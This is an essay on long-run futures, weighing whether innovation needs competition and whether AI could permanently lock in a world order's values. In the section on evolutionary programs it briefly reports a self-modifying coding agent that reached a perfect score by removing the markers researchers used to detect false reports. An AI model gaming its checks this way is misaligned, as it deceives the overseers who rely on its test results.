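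His answer to boredom requires an object that always exceeds the mind, but the object need not be infinite. If a mind can grasp 1,000 truths at once and never grows, it will never grasp the whole of a subject that contains a million. A mind whose capacity grew by one truth a century would grasp the whole subject in under a million centuries. A finite object can therefore be enough for rest, but not for the endless progress Gregory describes.

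Progress towards a finite good could continue for ever if the steps kept shrinking, as in the sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, but the blessed would eventually hardly notice them. The growth Edwards describes continues at a steady speed with no upper limit, so it requires an infinite good.

Having infinitely many steps left to take is not enough to make progress good, either. Someone who learnt to recite one more whole number every day would never finish, but would not be in heaven. Gregory and Edwards need a God who is endlessly good, so that every further step is worth taking. Leibniz looked for a similar source of endless progress in the created world. In *On the Ultimate Origination of Things* (1697), he argued that matter is infinitely divisible, so there will always be parts of it left to develop. But a table leg is also infinitely divisible in his sense, and Peer would learn nothing by carving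 ever smaller details into it.

People who don't believe in God might look to each other for something they could never finish knowing. Two friends who both keep changing may never fully know each other, even though each is finite at any moment, because each has changed slightly by the time the other understands her. This could last for ever only if both kept growing and each kept finding the other's growth worth her attention.

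## Whether lasting innovation needs competition

God gives Gregory's saints an endless supply of new things to see, but the people of World O have to create their own for ten centuries. Many economists and historians think people can keep innovating that long only if they compete with one another. If so, a world that united under one government might stagnate even if no one chose that.

"Competition" can mean at least three things. Ideas compete when people compare them and keep the more convincing ones, as astronomers did with the systems of Ptolemy and Copernicus. This doesn't require rival people, since one astronomer can compare both systems alone. Firms or research teams compete under common rules when they want the same customers or the same prize and an authority stops them from destroying each other's property. Sovereign powers compete with no authority above them, so a state that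 loses a dispute can't appeal to a court and may be conquered.

The argument that unity leads to stagnation has three premises:

1. Lasting innovation needs variation and selection. People have to keep trying new things, and they have to keep the better ones and drop the worse.
2. Only rivalry supplies both for long.
3. A unified world has no rivalry.

The first premise is fairly safe, but "rivalry" is ambiguous in the other two. If it means rivalry between sovereign powers, the third premise is true by definition, and the second implies that firms and scientists under one government could not keep innovating, which is a bold claim. If it means competition under common rules, the second premise is more plausible, but the third is false because Bostrom's democratic world republic could contain thousands of competing firms and universities.

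### Postrel on dynamism and stasis

The American writer Virginia Postrel based a political theory on a contrast similar to the one between World O and World S. In *Dynamic Tension*, a 1992 article in Reason, she distinguishes "dynamism", which treats civilisation as a continuing process of discovery, from "stasis", which seeks a single best order for society and then tries to preserve it. Kiesling (2024), in *Progress and Its Enemies*, adds that supporters of stasis may accept economic growth, provided experts can predict and control it. A government that scheduled its inventions a century ahead would therefore count as static in Postrel's sense, however many inventions it produced.

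Postrel (1999), in *Dynamism, Stasis, and Popular Culture*, takes her main example from Edward Bellamy's utopian novel *Looking Backward*. Its hero falls asleep in the nineteenth century and wakes in the year 2000 to find music piped into every home by telephone, which he would once have considered "the limit of human felicity". Listeners can choose among four live performances. A government monopoly plans the whole economy and supplies a new product only if people fill in a form asking for it. Clothes, food and music have hardly changed in a hundred years. Nobody could have asked for hip hop, because people can't request a kind of music that no one has yet imagined.

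Like the Cosmos Institute, Postrel argues that knowledge of what people might want is scattered among them, so no central office can collect it. She doubts that wise planners would have put something as impressive as the transistor into a pocket radio. That seems right, and scattered competitors did find many of the transistor's uses, but it was invented at Bell Labs, the research arm of a telephone monopoly.

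Postrel says dynamism requires freedom of conscience, speech and contract, as well as property rights, and that people must conserve these freedoms if civilisation is to evolve. Contracts and property need courts, so this is an argument for competition under common rules, which doesn't require more than one sovereign power. Her account doesn't rule out the single, ever-changing World State that Wells wanted, though she would presumably doubt that it would leave people alone for long.

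### Arrow against Schumpeter

Economists have disagreed since the 1940s about whether firms innovate more when they face competition. Joseph Schumpeter thought too much competition removes the reward for innovating. If rivals can copy a new drug the day after it appears, its inventor never recovers the cost of developing it.

Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopoly has less to gain from an invention than an outsider who can license it to a competitive industry. Suppose the monopoly makes £4 million a year with its old process and would make £10 million with a much cheaper one. The invention is worth £6 million a year to the monopoly, but an outsider could collect the whole £10 million in royalties from competing firms. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, proves that the monopoly's incentive is still weaker than the outsider's when the saving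 is small. He adds that even an inventor who licenses to competing firms usually has too little incentive, because other people get much of the benefit.

Arrow assumed that no newcomer could enter the monopoly's market. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption, as Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) describe in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, a review of the field. Suppose the monopoly will make £10 million if it gets the invention first, but if a newcomer gets it, the two will share the market and make £3 million each. The monopoly could lose £7 million, while the newcomer could gain only £3 million, so the monopoly will try harder. But this is a poor argument for a world without rivals, because the threat of a rival is what makes the monopoly try harder. *Product Innovation Incentives* finds another exception, in which a secure monopoly can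 have the stronger incentive if the invention is a new product instead of a cheaper way to make an old one.

### The inverted U

Theory allows either answer, so economists turned to data. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) studied 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured competition in an industry as 1 minus its average profit margin, so an industry with no margin scores 1. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often.

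Innovation rose with competition until the competition index reached about 0.95, then fell. On the fitted curve, an industry with a 10 per cent profit margin produces about 36 per cent less innovation than it would at the peak, and an industry with no margin produces about 44 per cent less.

A successful invention can create market power, so a simple correlation between competition and innovation might mislead. Aghion and colleagues also looked at changes in competition that had little to do with inventions, such as those caused by the Thatcher government's privatisations and the opening of the European single market. These policies affected different industries at different times. They found much the same curve.

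They explain the shape by how far apart the firms in an industry are. Suppose a firm with a technological lead makes a profit of 10 and the firm behind it makes nothing. Two firms that are level make 4 each if they mostly avoid undercutting one another, but only 1 each if they compete hard:

| | Mild competition | Hard competition |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of a level firm | 4 | 1 |
| What it gains by pulling ahead | 6 | 9 |
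| What a laggard gains by catching up | 4 | 1 |

Stronger competition gives evenly matched firms more reason to innovate so they can get ahead of each other, but it discourages firms that have fallen behind. Evenly matched firms seldom innovate when competition is mild, so most industries stay evenly matched and a little more competition increases innovation. If competition is already fierce, one firm soon pulls ahead in most industries and leaves a discouraged rival behind, so still more competition reduces innovation.

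Later studies found the inverted U in Swiss, Dutch and French data, but a negative relationship between competition and innovation in the United States and a positive one in Spain. Griffith and Van Reenen judge that the inverted U has "held up reasonably well", and that on average more competition goes with more innovation. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 paper, so an outsider's check is useful. In *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman fitted a different kind of curve to the 2005 paper's data and put the probability that it rises and then falls at over 99 per cent. His result depends on assuming, as that paper did, that the curve has the same shape in every industry. He did not test whether profit margins affect patents several years later.

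*Competition Laws and Corporate Innovation* uses a much larger sample, with over 1.4 million yearly observations of firms in 68 countries. Firms under stricter competition laws produced more patents, and more exploratory ones, though countries with strict laws may differ from others in many ways. Schumpeter's defenders often cite evidence about firm size instead. *Schumpeter's Vindication* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, describes an analysis of 95 studies in which larger firms innovated more on average. But a large firm can face plenty of competition, as Boeing and Airbus do from each other.

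All these firms operated under governments that enforced contracts and patents, so the studies are evidence about competition under common rules. They also cover decades rather than centuries. The left-hand side of the British curve describes industries with high profit margins, and we can't extend it to a world without competition.

### Opening Bell's patents

In 1956 the American government settled an antitrust case against Bell, which ran most of the country's telephones and made the equipment for them. Bell stayed intact but had to license all its existing patents for free. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other companies.

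In an earlier version of the study, Watzinger and colleagues estimated that the settlement raised this follow-on innovation by 17 per cent, mainly through young and small companies. The increase lasted, but it occurred only outside telecommunications. Bell still dominated the telephone business, so a small company that used Bell's patents to design a better switchboard would have had hardly anyone to sell it to.

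The settlement suggests that a monopoly can invent well but fail to find uses for its inventions. It also required an authority above the firms, since no small electronics company could have made Bell open its patents. Other cases suggest that competition can reduce innovation. A 2020 study mentioned by Griffith and Van Reenen found that prosecuted American cartels innovated more while they were fixing prices than after the government stopped them, perhaps because they had more money for research.

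### Europe's rival states

The evidence on rivalry between sovereign powers has to come from history. The philosopher David Hume argued in 1742 that learning does best among neighbouring independent states connected by trade. The economic historian Joel Mokyr made a similar argument about Europe between 1500 and 1700 in *A Culture of Growth* (2016). Europe had many rulers, and a thinker who offended one could often find protection from another. Thomas Hobbes fled to Paris before the English Civil War, wrote *Leviathan* there, and returned to England after offending people in Paris. After the Inquisition condemned Galileo, a printer in Leiden published his last major book.

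Mokyr thinks political fragmentation alone would not have been enough, because a mathematician whose work circulated only within a small duchy would have had few readers. Europe's scholars also belonged to what they called the Republic of Letters, a network that exchanged books and letters across political and religious borders. Members expected one another to share their findings, and they won reputations by persuading other scholars. Rivalry between rulers kept any one of them from shutting down the discussion, within which scholars' ideas competed under shared rules.

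Robert Allen, another economic historian, gives a different explanation of why industrialization began in Britain. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), he argues that British wages were high and coal was cheap, so labour-saving machines were worth inventing there. By his calculations, a spinning jenny paid well in England but hardly at all in France, although both countries belonged to the Republic of Letters. Mokyr's account can still help explain why Europeans had so much useful knowledge, but Allen's argument weakens the link from rival states to modern growth.

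India and China also complicate the link between competition and innovation. Eighteenth-century India had many states, often at war, but no industrial revolution. Song China was far more unified than Europe and the most inventive society of its time, though it had dangerous neighbours to the north. Mokyr can reply that India lacked Europe's network of scholars, but Europe is almost the only example of the combination he recommends, so it can't show how much each part contributed.

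Rivalry between sovereign states also affects what people invent. Philip Hoffman argues in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) that centuries of war made Europeans exceptionally good at gunpowder weapons. World O's people are unlikely to count better cannons among the discoveries that make up for their lost welfare.

### Many variants under one operator

Computer experiments can test more directly whether variation and selection need independent rivals, because one experimenter controls everything. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved programs to steer a simulated robot through mazes. The usual method keeps the programs whose robots finish nearest to the exit and makes altered copies of them. In a maze with dead ends near the exit, this method produced robots that drove into the dead ends, and it found the exit in only 3 of 40 attempts.

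Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignored where the exit was. It kept programs whose robots finished somewhere that earlier robots had not, and it solved the same maze in 39 of 40 attempts. Once robots had finished in the dead ends, later ones had to go elsewhere to count as new, and eventually one reached the exit. But novelty search lost most of its advantage when the researchers opened the maze's outer wall, because robots could then keep finishing in new places in the empty space outside without solving the maze.

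Several systems from 2025 combine variety with a test of quality. Jenny Zhang and colleagues built the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, an AI programming assistant that rewrites its own code. It keeps an archive of earlier versions and can start again from any of them, including some that scored badly. Over 80 rounds, its score on a set of programming tasks rose from 20 to 50 per cent. When the researchers made it build only on its latest version, it improved much less. *AlphaEvolve*, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, also did worse in its designers' tests without its pool of earlier programs.

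Choosing which versions to keep is difficult. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a paper on a related system, found that a version's own score was a poor guide to how good its descendants would be, so the system judged each version by its descendants instead. A planner who funded only this year's best laboratories might make the same mistake of judging future potential by current performance.

These experiments count against the second premise if it refers to independent powers. The programs compete for places in the archive, but one operator owns them all and sets the rules. The operator's test can also give misleading scores. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score without fixing the fault by removing the markers that researchers were using to detect false reports. The experiments last only days or weeks, and the operator wants them to continue throughout that time.

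### Rivals who share

Scientists have organised something similar. CERN, the European physics laboratory, has two large general-purpose detectors on the same collider. Separate teams designed them differently and analysed their own data, so when both found the Higgs boson in 2012, each result was a check on the other. The teams competed, but they shared a machine, a budget process and a standard of proof.

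Rivalry both helped and hindered research on the human genome. The public sequencing project sped up its timetable after a private company, Celera, entered the field in 1998. But Celera restricted the use of genes it had sequenced first, while the public project released its data freely. Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20 to 30 per cent.

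Arrow had given a general reason to expect this. At the start of a line of research, nobody knows which approach will work, so it makes sense to try many and gradually drop the less promising. But each decision about what to drop should draw on what all the projects have learnt, and firms that profit from keeping their findings secret won't share them. He concluded that free enterprise would invest too little in research, especially basic research, and that governments or other non-profit bodies should pay for more of it.

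### Whether one authority would keep it going

Most of this evidence favours competition under common rules, with results that everyone can use. A single world authority could provide that by paying rival teams, publishing their findings and breaking up monopolies, but it would have to keep doing so for centuries.

The economist Charles Hitch, commenting on Arrow's paper, described how the US military largely stopped holding competitions between prototypes. Before the Second World War, the Army Air Corps announced when it wanted a new aircraft, and any company could build prototypes at its own expense. The Air Corps flew them against each other and gave the winner a production contract. By the time Hitch wrote, the Air Force usually chose between drawings, because developing a new aircraft or missile could cost as much as $2 billion and paying for several seemed extravagant. Companies promised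 too much on paper, and once the Air Force had picked a winner, that company had no competitor left.

A world government might suppress innovation without intending to. A second team working on the same problem nearly always looks wasteful to whoever is paying for the first, so the government might close competing laboratories one at a time, each for a sensible reason.

Other authorities have stopped exploration deliberately. From 1405 the Ming emperors sent huge fleets under Zheng He as far as East Africa, then ended the voyages in the 1430s. No other Chinese ruler was in a position to continue them, whereas Columbus could go to Spain after the king of Portugal refused him. However, central power had also made Zheng He's voyages possible, and the Ming court had an expensive northern frontier to defend. Soviet genetics is a clearer case. Stalin's government banned it in 1948 in favour of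 Trofim Lysenko's theories. When Soviet biologists returned to the subject in the 1960s, they could learn what foreigners had discovered in the meantime, but if a world government made the same mistake, there would be no foreigners to learn from.

Suppose that any government has a 5 per cent chance each century of shutting down free inquiry for good. A single world government would then have about a 40 per cent chance of doing so within ten centuries. If ten independent governments ran the same risk separately, the chance of all ten doing so would be about 1 in 9,000. Real governments imitate each other, so the true chance would be higher, but several powers still offer much better protection than one. However, rival governments also fight, and if their rivalry carried a 5 per cent chance each century of a war that destroyed civilisation, they would have about a 40 per cent chance of losing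 everything in the same period. These figures are invented, and we don't know which risk is larger.

In a passage that Reason quotes, the economist Nathan Rosenberg says capitalism worked partly because it left investment decisions to many people who lacked the power to stop at least some others "from proving them wrong". Firms under common rules still lack that power. A singleton would have it, because by Bostrom's definition it can prevent any threat to its supremacy, and its rulers may see a threat in a new religion or an unwelcome discovery. Rosenberg's view suggests that they would need to give up that power. They could limit themselves by letting provinces make their own laws and fund their own research, and by letting anyone move between them. A scholar in trouble could then flee to another province, as Hobbes fled across the Channel, but only while the central government kept its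 promise to leave the provinces alone.

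## What a locked-in world order would give up

A scholar who depends on such a promise has reason to want it locked in, so that no later government can break it. But a government that could make a good promise permanent could also make a bad rule permanent, such as a ban on her subject.

Since unity and stasis are separate matters, there are four kinds of world order to consider:

| | Static | Changing |
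|---|---|---|
| Singleton | Huxley's World State, which suppresses any art or science that might unsettle people | Wells's World State, whose citizens keep altering even their language |
| Multipolar | Powers that have divided up the galaxy, can't conquer one another, and keep their own societies as they are | Europe between 1500 and 1700, with its rival rulers and travelling scholars |

The galactic powers are more plausible than they seem, if people ever settle other stars. MacAskill thinks star systems are probably easier to defend than to attack, because an invader would have to cross light years of space in full view of the defenders. Whoever claimed a star first could then keep it indefinitely, though ideas might still spread between stars.

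Worlds that keep changing also differ in how open they are. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, describes a future in which societies compete by force forever, and the most ambitious and aggressive beings come to fill most of the galaxy. Rulers and borders keep changing there, but the same kind of being always wins. He contrasts this with "true dynamism", where the future stays unpredictable, perhaps because people have adopted measures that enforce some diversity and even randomness. Keeping a world open may therefore require locking in measures like these.

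### Rulers, values, rules and culture

A ruler can be locked in even if their values are not. If an immortal queen changed her mind every century, her subjects could never replace her, but they might persuade her. MacAskill allows that a dictator could reflect on his values or give up power, but doubts that many would. Moral progress often depends on open debate, and a dictator never has to listen to anyone who disagrees with him.

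Values can also outlive the people who hold them, and MacAskill thinks their persistence matters much more than that of any particular person or regime. If the strongest powers of 1700 had been able to fix their values permanently, their descendants might still be trading slaves.

Fixed rules can leave much more room for change. Chess has had nearly the same rules for five centuries, and players still find new ideas in it. A world that fixed only its culture would lose all future music and literature, but its people could still vote out a bad government.

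### How a world could become fixed

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) list four things that have brought down regimes: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology and internal rebellion. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, might eliminate all four. A world government would have no foreign enemies, its AI officials would neither die nor rebel, and its lead would be too great for any new invention to overturn.

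Such a government would have to preserve its founders' values, keep its officials loyal to them and survive disasters. Written constitutions preserve values poorly, because they record little of what their writers thought. Similarly, the Bible doesn't mention organ transplants, and nobody can ask the people who wrote it about them. But a stored artificial mind could answer new questions, and engineers could protect it from errors by keeping several copies. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of getting some detail wrong, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so the government would have to store them far apart.

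Keeping officials loyal is harder, because an official who keeps learning may come to want different things. The government could restart an original copy of the official to decide difficult cases. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution.

Finnveden and colleagues consider loyalty the least certain part of their argument, since nobody yet knows how to give an AI system exactly the values its designers intend. They are most confident about a civilisation that lasts for millions of years on Earth, because it could give up economic growth and new technology. It could even forbid philosophy that might change its officials' minds. The safest way to lock in values may therefore be to give up most of what makes World O attractive.

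MacAskill adds that rulers could design the next generation to share their values. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If morality advances the same way, parents who could choose their children's values might end moral progress even if they meant well.

Rulers would not need all this technology at the start. They might first secure their power for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use those to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling in its first decade. If the risk never changed, the regime would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of lasting 500 years. If the risk halved every decade, it would have about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever. But if the risk fell more slowly, to a half,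 then a third, then a quarter of its original level, and so on, the regime would be certain to fall eventually.

### Reasons to doubt it

Societies have always changed, but MacAskill argues that they could still stop, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. The ball settles because friction slows it, so the comparison works only if something will slow social change too. Removing one source of change, such as aging, may have little effect. Finnveden and colleagues mention an estimate by Anders Sandberg that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

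A critique on the blog Overcoming Bias argued that competition between societies might also prevent lock-in, because a government that controlled everything at home could still face attack from abroad. Karnofsky answers with three possibilities, any of which would remove this obstacle: the first country to develop advanced AI might dominate the rest, the major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or defence might be easier than attack.

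Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost no one may choose to build an institution they could never change later. But Karnofsky argues that an open society has to keep choosing openness, whereas a few years under people who want lock-in could end it permanently. Over a long enough time, this makes lock-in a serious danger to an open society unless it protects itself.

### Citizens who don't object

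A society can also stop changing because its members are comfortable. In *Technological Utopianism and the Idea of Justice*, Sand (2024) compares *Brave New World* with the film *WALL-E*, an example he takes from the philosopher John Danaher. In the film, robots feed and entertain the passengers of a spaceship, who have lost any wish for another life. Sand thinks Huxley's state is more clearly bad because it punishes people who want to live differently. He isn't worried about stagnation itself, as long as institutions leave room for "creative leaps". The passengers have that room, and they go back to Earth at the end of the film.

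This seems a good way to distinguish a settled society from a locked-in one, but it fails if rulers can design their citizens. MacAskill points out that a dictator wouldn't need secret police if he were certain that nobody would ever rebel. Subjects designed to be loyal would sincerely endorse him, and nobody would be punished for dissenting because nobody would dissent. Their consent would be evidence only that the design had worked.

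### Nozick's framework

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a world in which the rules are fixed and almost everything else can change. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he lists people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and Moses, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He thinks not, so his utopia is a framework in which anyone can found, join or leave a community. A community may abolish private property or require its members to pray at dawn, but it may not force outsiders to join or stop members from leaving. A central authority protects these rights, settles disputes between communities and does little else.

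People would discover which communities work by living in them and leaving the bad ones, so the framework allows the trial and error that Popper wanted. But it doesn't settle who may change the framework itself. If a majority may, it could vote to abolish the right to leave. If nobody may, any mistake its founders make will be permanent. They have to decide, for example, who counts as a person with rights. America's founders allowed slavery, and later generations could correct that only because they could amend the Constitution.

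Germany's constitution is only partly locked in. Two-thirds majorities in both chambers can amend most of it, but no majority may remove its protection of human dignity or the principle of democracy. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Nozick's framework could permanently protect the right to leave and allow amendments to the rest.

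Communities that choose stasis are a harder test. A village that has sung the same songs for three hundred years can go on singing them as long as the singers are free to leave. Its children, however, didn't choose to live there. Nozick said that children must somehow learn about the alternatives, but a community may believe that such knowledge would destroy it. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, when most are about fourteen. A girl who leaves school then can still leave the Amish as an adult, but she will find it harder to earn a living elsewhere. If the framework required more schooling, it would be easier for her to leave, but her parents' way of life would be harder to preserve.

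One could favour the schooling, but a strict defender of tradition can reply that no upbringing is neutral. Nozick's framework has to favour one side, so its rules can't be entirely separate from the ways of life they permit. The framework also can't guarantee change. If every community chose stasis, Nozick's world would look much like World S, though its people could start changing again whenever they liked.

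### What waiting is worth

People who aren't sure they have found the right values can keep their options open, but this may be risky. Suppose that locking in values now has a 40 per cent chance of fixing the right ones, and that the future is worth 100 if they are right and 10 if they are wrong. Its average value is

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46.

If people wait and think, their chance of choosing the right values rises to 70 per cent, which would make the future worth 73 on average. Suppose there is also a 20 per cent chance that they lose everything in the meantime, perhaps in a war. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 73 = 58.4, which is still better than the 46 they would get on average by choosing now. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk exceeds about 37 per cent, because 63 per cent of 73 is about 46.

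The result depends heavily on how bad the wrong values are:

| Value of a future with the wrong values | Lock in now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 76 | 70.4 |
| 10 | 46 | 58.4 |
| −100 | −20 | 32 |

People should lock in their values now and avoid the danger if mistakes would be mild, but if mistakes would be terrible, locking in now is worse on average than losing everything.

Waiting is also worthwhile only if it improves people's judgement enough. With a 20 per cent risk and the original values of 100 and 10, it must raise the chance of getting the values right from 40 to at least 53 per cent. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives reasons to doubt that people's moral views will converge very far. People agree about health, wealth and freedom partly because these help with almost any aim, so they may still disagree about what to use them for. Hedonists and desire theorists, for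 example, both recommend good health, though neither group thinks it good for its own sake.

Waiting may be worthwhile at first but not indefinitely. Suppose people have survived the first wait, and a second would raise their chance from 70 to 80 per cent at the same 20 per cent risk. Waiting again would be worth 65.6, compared with 73 for locking in at once, so they should stop waiting. The calculation supports keeping options open only until the answer is clear enough.

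A limited lock-in can make waiting safer. If a permanent ban on certain weapons cut the risk during the first wait from 20 to 5 per cent, the value of waiting would rise from 58.4 to about 69. But MacAskill warns that even a few minimal moral rules could lead step by step to a much more thorough lock-in.

### What an open world could lose

An open order can also lose good values. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom challenges the belief that evolution tends to produce better and better forms of life. In one of his scenarios, minds that do nothing but work gradually replace minds that also enjoy music, games and jokes, because such pleasures no longer help anyone compete. If the two kinds start out equal in number and the ratio of workers to music lovers rises by 1 per cent a year, after a thousand years there will be about 21,000 workers for every music lover, even though nobody chose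 that result.

Bostrom argues that we have no strong reason to rule this outcome out, though he doesn't predict it. If evolution leads that way, he thinks the only remedy may be a singleton that changes which kinds of being succeed, for example by taxing the workers to support the music lovers. World O would then need a permanent authority to stay worth living in.

That is a strong reason to restrain competition, but a weaker reason to fix a society's values in detail. A rule against driving out the music lovers needn't specify what music they play. The singleton could also support the wrong kinds of being, and no rival would be left to stop it. MacAskill notes that locking in one's values can seem morally required, because otherwise fascists might one day take over. But a fascist could reason the same way about democrats. Anyone in power could use this argument to justify making their power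 permanent, whether or not their values are good.

### Variety as a public good

People might also need to coordinate to keep their world varied. Forethought's Saturation View values variety for its own sake. In a reply to its critics, MacAskill suggests that variety could be a "moral public good", something many people want to exist for moral reasons but nobody has enough reason to pay for alone.

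Suppose ten communities can each choose the best way of life, worth 100 to them, or a distinctive one worth 98. Each distinctive way of life is also worth half a unit to every community, including the one that lives it, because all of them are glad it exists. A community that becomes distinctive alone loses 2 units and gains only half a unit, so each prefers the best life and all ten end up the same, at 100. If all ten became distinctive, each would get 98 plus 5, or 103. But any one of them could then switch back to the best life and get 104.5, so the arrangement needs a way to stop communities from switching.

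Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that this kind of free-riding is surprisingly hard to overcome with voluntary contracts, even with very advanced technology. It tentatively recommends spreading power widely while letting a government tax people for goods they vote for. This counts against a world with millions of independent states, and against Nozick's framework, in which the central authority may not tax communities for such goods. Bostrom likewise thinks a good singleton could solve coordination problems that independent powers might never solve.

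The case for coordination depends on what people want, though. Forethought accepts that if people spend a fixed share of their income on shared moral goods whatever the price, as many seem to do now, coordination won't make them spend more. A government that enforced variety might also have to forbid some communities to live as they think best. Subsidies would be less intrusive. If every community paid 2 units into a fund that paid 2 units to each distinctive community, becoming distinctive would cost nothing overall, and each community would gain its own half unit by doing so.

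### Laws that expire

MacAskill proposes that new global institutions should be explicitly temporary. A treaty on the ownership of space or the rights of AI systems might lapse after twenty years unless its members renewed it. In a letter to Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that "the earth belongs always to the living generation", and that every constitution and law should therefore expire after nineteen years. MacAskill points out that this argument wouldn't apply to immortals, who would be bound only by their own earlier decisions. He suggests that over long enough periods we should treat a person's future self as somebody else.

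Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began with temporary agreements. Negotiations over permanent agreements started five years later, and the permanent agreements took effect four years after that. MacAskill thinks countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms weren't final.

Temporary laws can last a long time. The British Parliament brought back income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure and still has to renew it every year, but has never let it lapse. Expiry can also remove a law that people need. The United States banned many assault weapons in 1994, and the ban ended ten years later because Congress didn't renew it. MacAskill adds that governments might waste enormous resources competing for influence whenever a major agreement came up for renewal.

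The greatest danger is that whoever holds power under a temporary agreement will use that power to control its renewal, as a regime close to securing permanent power would. AI systems that could enforce a treaty for ever might help, because they could also enforce its expiry. But a law requiring all laws to expire would itself have to be permanent. If it lapsed after nineteen years like the others, the next generation could pass laws meant to last for ever.
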